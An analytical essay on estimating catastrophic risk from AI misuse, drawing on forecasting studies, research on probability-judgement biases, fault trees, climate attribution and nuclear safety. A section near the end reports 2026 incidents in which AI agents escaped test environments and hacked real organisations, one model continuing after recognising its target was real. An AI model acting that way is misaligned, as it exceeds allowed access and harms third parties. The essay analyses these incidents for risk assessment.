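In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) directly asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the overall probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

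| Source | Event | Without the AI capabilities | With them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by one person or a very small group | 0.15% a year (range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% a year (range 0.15–13%) | about 7 times |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti's report, median | Same | 0.1% a year (range 0.01–1%) | 0.6% a year (range 0.1–3.3%) | 6 times |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 1.5% in 2028 | 5 times |

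These increases are similar, even though the studies used different methods and assumed different AI capabilities. But the studies were not fully independent. Righetti worked on both, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of reviewers. The reviewers made their estimates while reviewing Righetti's report, so its numbers may have influenced theirs.

Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates for 2028 mostly fell slightly after Hong and colleagues' trial, and converged once the forecasters had seen the results and one another's answers. The forecasters also said they would expect the probability of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

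If risk were simply the product of the probabilities of each step, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would increase risk fivefold. The forecasters may have expected a smaller increase because many possible outbreaks would not involve novices. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and became five times as dangerous while everyone else stayed the same, total risk would double.

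A conditional forecast of this kind also reflects more than the effect of AI. A world in which AI matches a top team of virologists by 2028 would probably differ from the expected one in other ways too, perhaps with better vaccines or cheaper laboratory equipment, and forecasters include those differences in their answers. To isolate the uplift attackers get from AI, the question would have to change only their access to it and hold the rest of the world fixed.

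None of these numbers establishes the overall level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases that risk, partly because weapons are hard to produce physically and uplift studies are hard to run.

### Single values or broad bands

With uncertainty this large, analysts can reasonably doubt whether "1.0% a year" means much. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose using broad bands instead. As Murray and colleagues describe the proposal, an assessor chooses one band for the severity of the harm and another for its likelihood, then combines them into one of ten risk levels. The bands span orders of magnitude, so one might run from 1% to 10%. To choose the likelihood band, the assessor multiplies the chances that an AI model has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Jackson and colleagues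 add that assessors must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

Bands keep people from treating a guess as a measurement, but even a tenfold band can be too narrow. Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% is almost ninetyfold and spans parts of three tenfold bands. The uncertainty also grows when an assessor multiplies banded factors. Three factors with tenfold bands produce a thousandfold range. Monte Carlo simulation can give a narrower one. If the errors are independent and each factor's values are evenly distributed on a log scale within its band, 90% of the products fall within about a 46-fold range.

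Bands can also hide the effect an uplift estimate is meant to show. If one band runs from 0.1% to 1%, the sixfold increase the reviewers estimated, from 0.1% to 0.6%, would not change the risk level, but a much smaller increase, from 0.9% to 1.1%, would raise it.

Murray and colleagues defend giving specific numbers because others can show them to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much cybercrime damage and the damage stays level, its builders have to re-examine their estimates, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. Regulators may also need numbers. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

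Whether to use a number with a range or broad bands depends on what the analyst is estimating. Uplift is often less uncertain than overall risk, because some unknown factors, such as the damage per success, may be the same with and without AI and cancel out of the ratio. It therefore makes sense to estimate uplift as a number with a range, since broad bands could hide a sixfold increase. For the overall risk from AI misuse, the evidence usually supports only broad bands, because nobody can validate the number of attackers or account for omitted pathways.

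## How a detailed story distorts probability judgements

Experts usually read a detailed scenario before they estimate the chance of an attack. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to believe but less probable. Suppose a city's subway has a 2% chance of flooding next year. If hurricanes cause half of such floods, and the water comes in through the lowest station in half of those, the chance of a hurricane flooding the subway through its lowest station is 0.5%. Readers may still think this more likely than a flood of any kind, because it is easier to picture.

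The probability that A and B both happen can never be higher than the probability of A alone. Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule the conjunction fallacy. A storyline does not break the rule, because it comes without a prior probability, but someone who reads the storyline and then estimates how likely the harm is can break it.

### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested more than 3,000 people on problems of this kind. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half the students estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for a flood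 with any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake.

That July they ran a similar experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, and gave 0.47%, more than three times as much. The inconsistency is larger than this ratio suggests, because the countries could also have suspended relations for other reasons. If an invasion accounted for half of the risk, the second group's estimate would imply a 0.94% chance of suspension, nearly seven times what the first group gave.

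Each group saw only one of the two questions. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group therefore can't have taken "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Many people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler version of it, even when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than a bank teller, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. "Likely" can mean "plausible" in everyday English, so perhaps the students were judging how well each description fitted her. But when the researchers asked another group which statement they would rather bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had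 taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake in a version with a rating scale.

Expertise in the subject did not help either. In five medical problems, doctors compared a symptom that was unusual for the patient's condition with the same symptom plus a typical one. On average, 91% of them ranked the pair as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

Another experiment tested the effect of a causal link, which makes it especially relevant to storylines. Students read about a man chosen at random from a health survey. When they compared "he has had a heart attack" with "he has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% wrongly thought the second was more probable. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely the effect is *given the cause*, and that this higher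 figure raises their estimate of both happening. A reader who does this with a storyline treats a conditional estimate as the probability of the whole story.

These percentages do not show how often people make the mistake in ordinary work, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to provoke it.

### Causes missing from a fault tree

A storyline can also make people underestimate everything it leaves out. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) about cars that will not start. Some students saw a fault tree with six main causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Others saw the tree with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause.

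If people noticed what was missing, they would add the removed causes' share to "all other problems". In the full tree, students gave a combined 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief such as vandalism, and 7.8% to other problems. Without those three branches, "all other problems" should have received 46.8%, but it received only 14%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also gives results for a second shortened tree and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

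| Group | Causes removed | "All other problems" in the full tree | In the shortened tree | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same causes removed, the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary correction and the students 16%, although there were only 29 mechanics in total. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

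In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete set of storylines could likewise make the overall risk seem lower, even if each storyline in the set seems more likely than it is.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) consider three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The original instructions warned that the list of causes was probably incomplete, so a general warning is evidently not enough.

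### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a theory that can explain both results. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

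where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B.

According to the theory, a general description also usually gets less support than a list of the specific possibilities it contains. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes". Listing the possibilities, which psychologists call "unpacking", may remind people of some they had overlooked or draw their attention to some they already knew.

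Suppose a company has been hacked, and the attackers got in through a fake email, a stolen password, a software flaw or a dishonest employee. An investigator's support for the email is 4, and the support for each of the others is 2. If the investigator considers all four, the judged probability of the email is 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. But if the investigator compares "a fake email" with "some other way", they may not think through the alternatives, whose combined support may fall from 6 to 3. The judged probability of the email then rises to 4 / (4 + 3), or 57%, without any new evidence. The same thing happened with the fault tree, where "all other problems" received too little support because nobody had listed the problems.

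The theory explains the flood experiment in a similar way. People who consider "a massive flood" may not think of earthquakes, so that possibility adds no support for a flood. Mentioning the earthquake adds that support, and the specific flood can end up with more support than the general one.

Judged probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. If the investigator judged each of the four causes separately, and always halved the combined support for the alternatives, the answers would be 57% for the email and 33% for each of the others, a total of 157%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) tested this prediction in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. They told 115 people one course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of economics, political science, psychology and sociology. The student had to have one of these majors, yet only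 seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less.

The totals for the four majors were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit all four, than when it was physics or French literature. So evidence that fits every possibility can make all of them seem more likely, even if it barely favours one over another. An analyst who asks experts about ten storylines separately should expect the same problem. A detail such as "the attackers are well funded" could raise all ten estimates, and their total might exceed any reasonable estimate of the overall risk.

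### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the others did.

The effect can reverse when the outcome is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Trying to imagine having it made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were vaguer, such as an inflamed liver. A storyline with a step that is hard to picture might therefore lower an expert's estimate, even if that step is quite likely.

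Adding an explanation to an event can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank what the police might find. One version of the list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and the other added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. When the list gave no motive, 23% of students ranked the killing above drug addiction, compared with 50% when it gave one. Yet the motive made the statement less probable, because he could have killed an employee for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in other problems when the motive was plausible but did not immediately come to mind. Analysts look for explanations of this kind when they build a storyline.

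### The opposite bias

Shepherd and colleagues recommend storylines partly to correct the opposite bias, citing mainly historical evidence. They argue that people act as if a disaster is less likely than it really is when they have not experienced one recently, and more likely than it really is when they have. The Netherlands built the Delta Works, and Britain the Thames Barrier, only after the North Sea flood of 1953. A popular magazine article about a possible earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest arguably led the US government to prepare before any such disaster had happened.

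These cases show that governments often spend money after a disaster, but not that they had misjudged its probability. A disaster also provides new evidence about the danger and makes spending easier to justify to voters. Slovic and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Robert Kates, who reported in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods. They also note that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade.

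But people sometimes overestimate dangers they have never lived through. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated most of the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Floods killed about 205 people a year, and the estimate was 736. A tendency to avoid very high and very low numbers could explain some of this, but not the difference between tornadoes and lightning, which each killed about 100 people a year. The estimate was 564 for tornadoes and 91 for lightning. Two newspapers that researchers sampled over a year had reported a total of 61 tornado deaths and one lightning death.

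Both biases probably arise because people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. They neglect dangers that nobody mentions and may exaggerate those they have heard described vividly. A storyline can draw attention to a neglected danger, which is useful if the danger deserves it, but people may still misjudge its probability. In the 1970s, leading researchers in genetic engineering publicised some hypothetical risks of their work. Speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and the researchers soon regretted raising the subject.

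The Poland experiment is consistent with both claims. The forecasters who averaged 0.14% may have neglected a real route to a diplomatic crisis, or those who averaged 0.47% may have found the story too convincing. The experiment shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and help set limits on its probability, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

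### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask experts for an estimate before they read the storyline. The Poland experiment supports this indirectly, because it shows how far a scenario can move an estimate. The first estimate may be too low if the expert has overlooked a pathway, so it is better to ask for a second estimate after the storyline and for the reason behind any change. Learning of a new mechanism is a good reason to raise an estimate, but finding the harm easier to picture is not. Neither of the two experiments at the Istanbul congress tested this procedure, and experts may be reluctant to change an estimate they have already given.

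Changing the question has stronger support as a way to reduce these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. The error rate fell to 31% when the researchers also asked for the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they made both changes. An analyst could ask, "Out of 100 attempts like this, how many would get past the first defence, and how many of those would cause the harm?" This makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, and it may work less well for an event that nobody can imagine happening 100 times.

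The analyst can also unpack the alternatives in as much detail as the storyline. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) tested this with 32 people who plan searches for missing hikers and hunters. Planners divide a search area into segments and estimate the chance that the missing person is in each one or outside the area. Hill had earlier found that the most common reason searches took too long was that the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

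In the experiment, the planners estimated where a fictional deer hunter might be. Half of them then considered five segments of the search area, and the others considered five ways the hunter could have left it. The average estimated probability that he was outside the area fell from 16% to 14% in the first group and rose from 19% to 22% in the second. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had considered in detail. Because the hunter was fictional, there is no way to tell which group's estimates were more accurate.

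Unpacking an event into unusual examples can also make people think it less likely, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. The alternatives should therefore include the most common ones. The analyst should also require all the probabilities to add up to 100%, because experts may otherwise raise every estimate.

A story in which the harm is averted is a form of unpacking, because it gives details of an alternative that the storyline leaves vague. Under support theory, this should lower the estimate of harm, but the evidence is indirect. One such story may not be enough, because a multi-step attack can fail at any step. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, it fails 67% of the time, but no more than 20% of attempts fail at any one step. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias judgement towards outcomes that follow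 from a series of likely steps and away from outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. It would be better to briefly describe a failure at each step than to write one vivid story about a heroic defender.

Organisations can also have different people write the storylines and estimate the probabilities. The experiments on imagining and explaining suggest that writers will find their own stories too convincing, especially after working on them for months. But this can't remove the effect of reading a story. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the scenario about Poland, and those who read it still gave the higher estimate.

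## What happens when harm comes from outside the scenario

An expert who avoids all of these biases still judges only the pathways that somebody has described, and harm can come from outside them in two ways. First, the factor being varied may also change a condition that the storyline holds fixed. For example, an analyst might estimate how much a new AI model would help a thief while holding a bank's defences fixed, although the bank could use the same model to repair its software. Second, the harm may belong to a different scenario, as when a city protects its subway against hurricanes and a burst water main floods it.

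Leaving out a pathway through a fixed condition can make the estimate too high or too low, while leaving out a scenario can only make the estimate of overall risk too low.

### The German flood of 2013

Between 30 May and 2 June 2013, three low-pressure systems in a row moved over central Europe and stalled against the Alps. Some places received a month's rain in a day or two, and the Danube and the Elbe flooded. The spring had been cold and wet, so the soil was already saturated and the snow was melting late, which made the floods worse.

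The region had warmed by about 0.9 °C at that time of year. At 7% more water vapour per degree, the same weather should bring about 6% more rain. In *The attribution question* (2016), Otto, van Oldenborgh and colleagues write that if nothing else had changed, rain as heavy as that of 2013 in the upper Elbe would have come once in 200 years before the warming and once in 120 years after it. That would make it about 1.7 times as likely. They describe the 6% as an increase in the likelihood of such rain, but that would only turn once in 200 years into once in 189. The figure of 120 makes sense if the 6% refers to the amount of rain. As with the Russian heat wave, a small increase in the amount can make an extreme much more frequent.

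A storyline that held the weather fixed would include only this effect. In *The heavy precipitation event of May–June 2013 in the upper Danube* (2014), Schaller, Otto and colleagues had already let the weather vary, using a regional climate model to simulate 2013 many times as it was and many times without human influence. Climate models disagree about how much people have warmed the sea, so the researchers made 25 versions of the world without human influence. Heavy rain was more common than in the real climate in about half of these versions and less common in about half.

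In these simulations, the once-in-200-years rain was still expected once in 200 years, with a 90% range of 144 to 413 years. Heat and moisture alone would have shortened that to 120 years, which is outside the range, so Otto and colleagues conclude that the circulation also played an important role. If the offset came entirely from a change in how often the weather pattern occurs, patterns like that of 2013 would have to be about 40% rarer than before the warming (1.67 × 0.6 ≈ 1).

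Otto and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination, without measuring a change in the circulation. The model also had substantial errors, giving about 20% too much heavy rain for the Elbe and about 20% too little for the Danube. Rainfall records from 1950 to 2012 are weakly consistent with no change, because the trends in the two river basins went in opposite directions and neither was statistically significant. Schaller and colleagues were more cautious and reported only that they found no evidence that climate change had made such rain more or less likely.

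Their simulations also fixed a condition, since every run used the sea surface temperatures of 2013, either as observed or with the human influence subtracted. The result leaves out any effect of warming on how often such a temperature pattern occurs. Researchers who let one condition vary usually still hold others fixed, so a probability from a climate model can also omit pathways.

### Why extreme events can mislead

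Otto and colleagues use a toy model to show how a cause can make one event worse while making such events rarer. The model is three equations, published by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1963, whose variables swing irregularly, a little like the weather. The researchers added a constant push to the equations. Over a long run, the push made high values of one variable, X, less common. But when they started the model shortly before a high value and removed the push, that peak was lower. A storyline of the peak would correctly show that the push had raised it, but someone who then expected a stronger push to bring more high peaks would be wrong.

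This is more likely with the most extreme events, because they tend to occur when several causes work in the same direction. Removing any one of those causes weakens the event, regardless of how that cause affects the frequency of similar events. A narrow description of the event makes the problem worse. If an analyst specifies the exact state of the air and sea, the event may depend on a precise combination of conditions, so every cause will seem essential.

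For this reason Otto and colleagues call the storyline question "intrinsically biased" towards an answer that may not help people assign blame or plan for the next disaster. A town on the Elbe deciding how high to build its flood wall needs to know how often such floods will come. If it learns only that warming added 6% to the rain in 2013, it may pay for protection against an increase in risk that has not happened. Otto and colleagues accept that the narrower question is useful for other purposes, such as testing whether a typical thunderstorm will bring more rain in a warmer climate.

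Changes in circulation can also make extremes worse, as examples in the same paper show. By one estimate, climate change has made heavy winter rain in southern England about 42% more likely, with a range from 0 to 160%. The same research also showed an increase in westerly weather, which a storyline with fixed winds would have missed. In the southwest of Western Australia, the warmer sea on its own should have brought more winter rain, but winters have become drier, mainly because human influence has changed the circulation. A storyline of a dry winter there might show that warming had made it slightly wetter, and so miss the main human contribution to the drought.

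The error can therefore go in either direction, and an analyst can't correct for it by lowering every conditional estimate by the same amount. The analyst has to ask how the varied factor affects each fixed condition.

A storyline of AI misuse can also misestimate harm if its mediators change, such as defences or the number of attacks. Suppose a new model would double an attacker's chance of success against today's defences. A storyline that held the mediators fixed would estimate that expected harm doubles. If defenders used the same model to repair their systems and blocked 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success would instead fall to 0.8 times its original value (2 × 0.4). If defenders did nothing and cheaper attacks doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm would be four times as high (2 × 2).

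### A complete list of scenarios

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long argued about missing scenarios. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two engineering consultants, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each possible scenario gives a set of three answers, and the risk is the complete set:

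R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as a list of scenarios s, each with its probability p and damage x. They prefer this list to the usual product of probability and damage because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product.

Kaplan and Garrick wrote partly in response to criticism of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident. Critics objected that the possible scenarios are endless, so any list is incomplete, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add one more entry, s with the subscript N + 1, for all scenarios not already on the list. They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but think it helps because people can stop arguing about whether something is missing and ask what probability to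 give the extra entry.

Analysts always have some evidence about the risk from unlisted scenarios, because none has happened yet. If one had, they would have put it on the list. They can work out how much this evidence should change their estimate by using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual chance of a catastrophe by an unlisted route is either 1% or 6%, and that the two are equally likely. The chance of 20 years without such a catastrophe is 82% (0.99²⁰) if the annual chance is 1%, and 29% if it is 6%. Twenty years without one would therefore raise the analyst's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 74%. Four years would raise it to only 55%.

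People have used frontier models widely for only about four years, and for most of that time the models were much less capable than they are now, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the omitted pathways are unlikely.

The extra entry is harder to fill in than the others because it needs one damage figure and one probability for everything from small accidents to disasters. An analyst can make the question clearer by first fixing the harm, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then asking how likely it is to happen in some way not on the list. Even then the estimate will probably be too low, since people shown a fault tree with missing branches assigned far too little probability to "all other problems".

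Kaplan and Garrick also point out that the list of scenarios is incomplete for every option. A country that decides against nuclear reactors has to get its electricity from something else, and an analysis of that choice will leave out scenarios too. This is a good reason not to reject a technology merely because its risk analysis is incomplete. But the lists may not be equally incomplete. Engineers have run coal plants for more than a century and have had time to discover most of the ways they can fail. The list for a new technology is likely to leave out more.

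### Three Mile Island and Covid-19

Kaplan and Garrick note that an entry such as "pipe break" is a category covering breaks of many kinds and sizes. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had shown how much a category like this can hide. On 28 March, a valve stuck open and the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the reactor's core melted.

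The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found a major flaw in how people had approached nuclear safety. Regulators and the industry had focused on the worst possible equipment failure, the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe. They studied it thoroughly and designed plants to survive it. They came to believe that if a plant could cope with a large break, they did not need to analyse smaller failures.

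However, a small leak poses a different problem from a large break. A large break leaves people no time to act, so the equipment has to respond automatically, whereas a small leak may develop slowly, and the outcome can depend on what the operators do. At Three Mile Island, the equipment failures were much less dramatic than the ones the engineers had analysed, but they confused the people in charge. The President's Commission thought that designers had perhaps concentrated on large breaks and so neglected what operators would need in a slow accident. It judged that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident significantly easier to manage.

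The analysts had also taken for granted that the operators would perform well. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described a mindset in which "the operator was a force for good". On this view, leaving operators out of the analysis was cautious, because they could only improve matters. At Three Mile Island, in a scenario that the engineers had not studied, the operators made matters worse.

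Preparing for the worst case covers less severe ones only if the same defences work against both, though planners often assume it always does. The neglected scenarios were combinations of minor failures, which the Commission said are likely to occur much more often than huge accidents.

Britain's only pandemic strategy before Covid-19, dating from 2011, was for influenza. The planners concentrated on coping with a disease that had already spread widely and gave too little thought to stopping one from spreading. In 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The planners had let a single disease stand for all pandemics, as the nuclear engineers had with large pipe breaks, though they had not underestimated how many people a pandemic could kill.

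Inquiries of this kind are a biased sample, because governments investigate disasters and not the occasions when a plan worked. The two cases show that a plan for one scenario can fail in another, but not how often this happens. It is also easy to see after an accident which scenario was missing, when beforehand it would have been one of hundreds the planners could have studied.

### AI agents that left their test environments

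A storyline of AI misuse starts with a person who wants to cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they had escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the event as a warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

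Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued its attack even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

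No malicious user took part in any of these incidents. The testers wanted the models to attack only an artificial target. An analyst who used a misuse storyline to look for the cause would wrongly conclude that removing a malicious user would prevent the harm. Safeguards that depend on detecting bad intentions, such as checks on who is using a model, would not have helped.

Anthropic believes the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour, but it had switched them off during the tests so it could measure what the models could do. Tests like these supply much of the evidence for storylines of misuse, and in this case the testing itself created a new danger.

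Researchers had worried about harm from autonomous AI for years. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, which already listed autonomous AI alongside misuse as a source of catastrophic risk. A set of storylines can therefore omit a known pathway because the analyst has chosen to study something else. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, as long as nobody mistakes the resulting estimate for the overall risk from AI.

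Kasirzadeh found other gaps in the early framework. They came from its definition of a catastrophe, which counted only large-scale devastation that an AI model had directly caused. The definition left out indirect routes, such as an AI arms race that ends in war. It also left out harm from several models together, such as when an attacker combines models that are each safe alone. More work on the individual storylines would not have revealed these pathways, because the definition had already excluded them.

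The incidents also weaken the argument that an unlisted scenario is unlikely because none has been recorded. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own case an "unprecedented cyber incident". Yet the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, three months earlier, and Anthropic discovered them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. When analysts count the years in which an unlisted scenario has not happened, they can therefore include years in which one happened and nobody noticed.

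None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic regards its own cases as mainly failures in how the tests were set up and run, and found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents are good precedents for the early steps of a pathway, in which an agent leaves its environment and breaks into other systems, but they provide little evidence about how likely the pathway is to end in disaster.

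### Estimates as lower bounds

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may give only lower bounds on the risk, because some scenarios are missing. Analysts have no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where experts have spent years cataloguing attackers' methods. It is likely to be worse for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there are no historical cases to start from.

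A lower bound doesn't show how far the true risk lies above it. If the modelled scenarios have a total probability of 2% a year, the overall risk could be 2.1% or 20%.

The estimate may not be a lower bound. It is one only if the figures for the modelled scenarios are not too high, and holding a condition fixed can make them too high. Suppose the 2% assumes that defenders do not react, and that their reaction would halve it to 1%. If missing scenarios add another 0.5%, the overall risk is 1.5%, which is below the supposed lower bound. Jackson and colleagues warn elsewhere in their report that leaving out the interactions between attackers, targets and defences can make estimates too low or too high.

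### How omitted pathways change the value of a safeguard

Suppose the modelled pathways carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and a new safeguard removes 90% of it. The reduction in total risk also depends on the omitted pathways, which the safeguard does not affect, so a developer who announced a 90% cut in risk could be overstating it. The totals in the table are sums of the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are this small.

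| Chance from omitted pathways | Total without the safeguard | Total with the safeguard | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 60% |
| 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

If the omitted pathways carry a 6% risk, even a perfect safeguard on the modelled ones would cut the total by only a quarter, from 8% to 6%. Further work on that safeguard would barely reduce the total risk, though it would keep improving the figure the developer reports.

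The safeguard removes 1.8 percentage points of risk in every row. The omitted pathways therefore don't affect whether it is worth its cost, provided that it leaves them unchanged, but they matter a great deal when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Omitted pathways can also matter when choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing measures. This is right if both measures act only on the modelled pathways, as two filters against the same type of request might. It can fail if one of them works more broadly. Faster vaccine production, for example, would help against an epidemic however it began. Suppose a broad measure removes 40% of the risk from every pathway. On the modelled pathways alone, it removes 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the narrow safeguard. If the omitted pathways carry a 1% risk, the broad measure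 removes 1.2 points in total, and if they carry 6%, it removes 3.2. The two measures are equal when the omitted pathways carry 2.5%, and the broad one is better above that.

To make this choice, the analyst only needs to judge whether the omitted pathways carry more or less than 2.5%. The evidence may not support even that judgement, but it is easier than estimating the overall risk.

### Attackers who switch routes

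These calculations assume that a safeguard on one pathway does not affect the others. This is reasonable for most natural hazards, since a flood wall in the Lötschen Valley would not make other storms more frequent. But an attacker blocked on one pathway can try another, as the thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 did after the company detected their first break-in that June.

Suppose a third of the attacks that the safeguard blocks succeed by an unguarded route instead. This adds back 0.6 of the 1.8 percentage points that the safeguard removes.

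| Chance from omitted pathways | Total without the safeguard | Total with the safeguard, no switching | Total with the safeguard, one-third switch | Reduction after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 40% |
| 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 15% |

The storyline holds the attacker's route fixed, but the safeguard leads attackers to change route, which moves the harm to a scenario that is not on the list. A developer who monitored only the guarded route would still see a 90% fall in successful attacks, and the safeguard would seem to have worked as expected.

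Switching may cancel only part of the benefit. Attackers presumably started with the route that seemed easiest to them, so the alternatives are likely to be slower, more expensive or less reliable, and some people will give up. But switching can increase total harm if the new route is more destructive. If each attack by the new route did four times as much damage, the third who switched would cause more harm than the safeguard had prevented (0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 1.8). This would require attackers to have overlooked the more damaging route, or had no reason to use it, before the safeguard was introduced. That is possible, but an analyst should have some evidence for it before rejecting a safeguard on these grounds.

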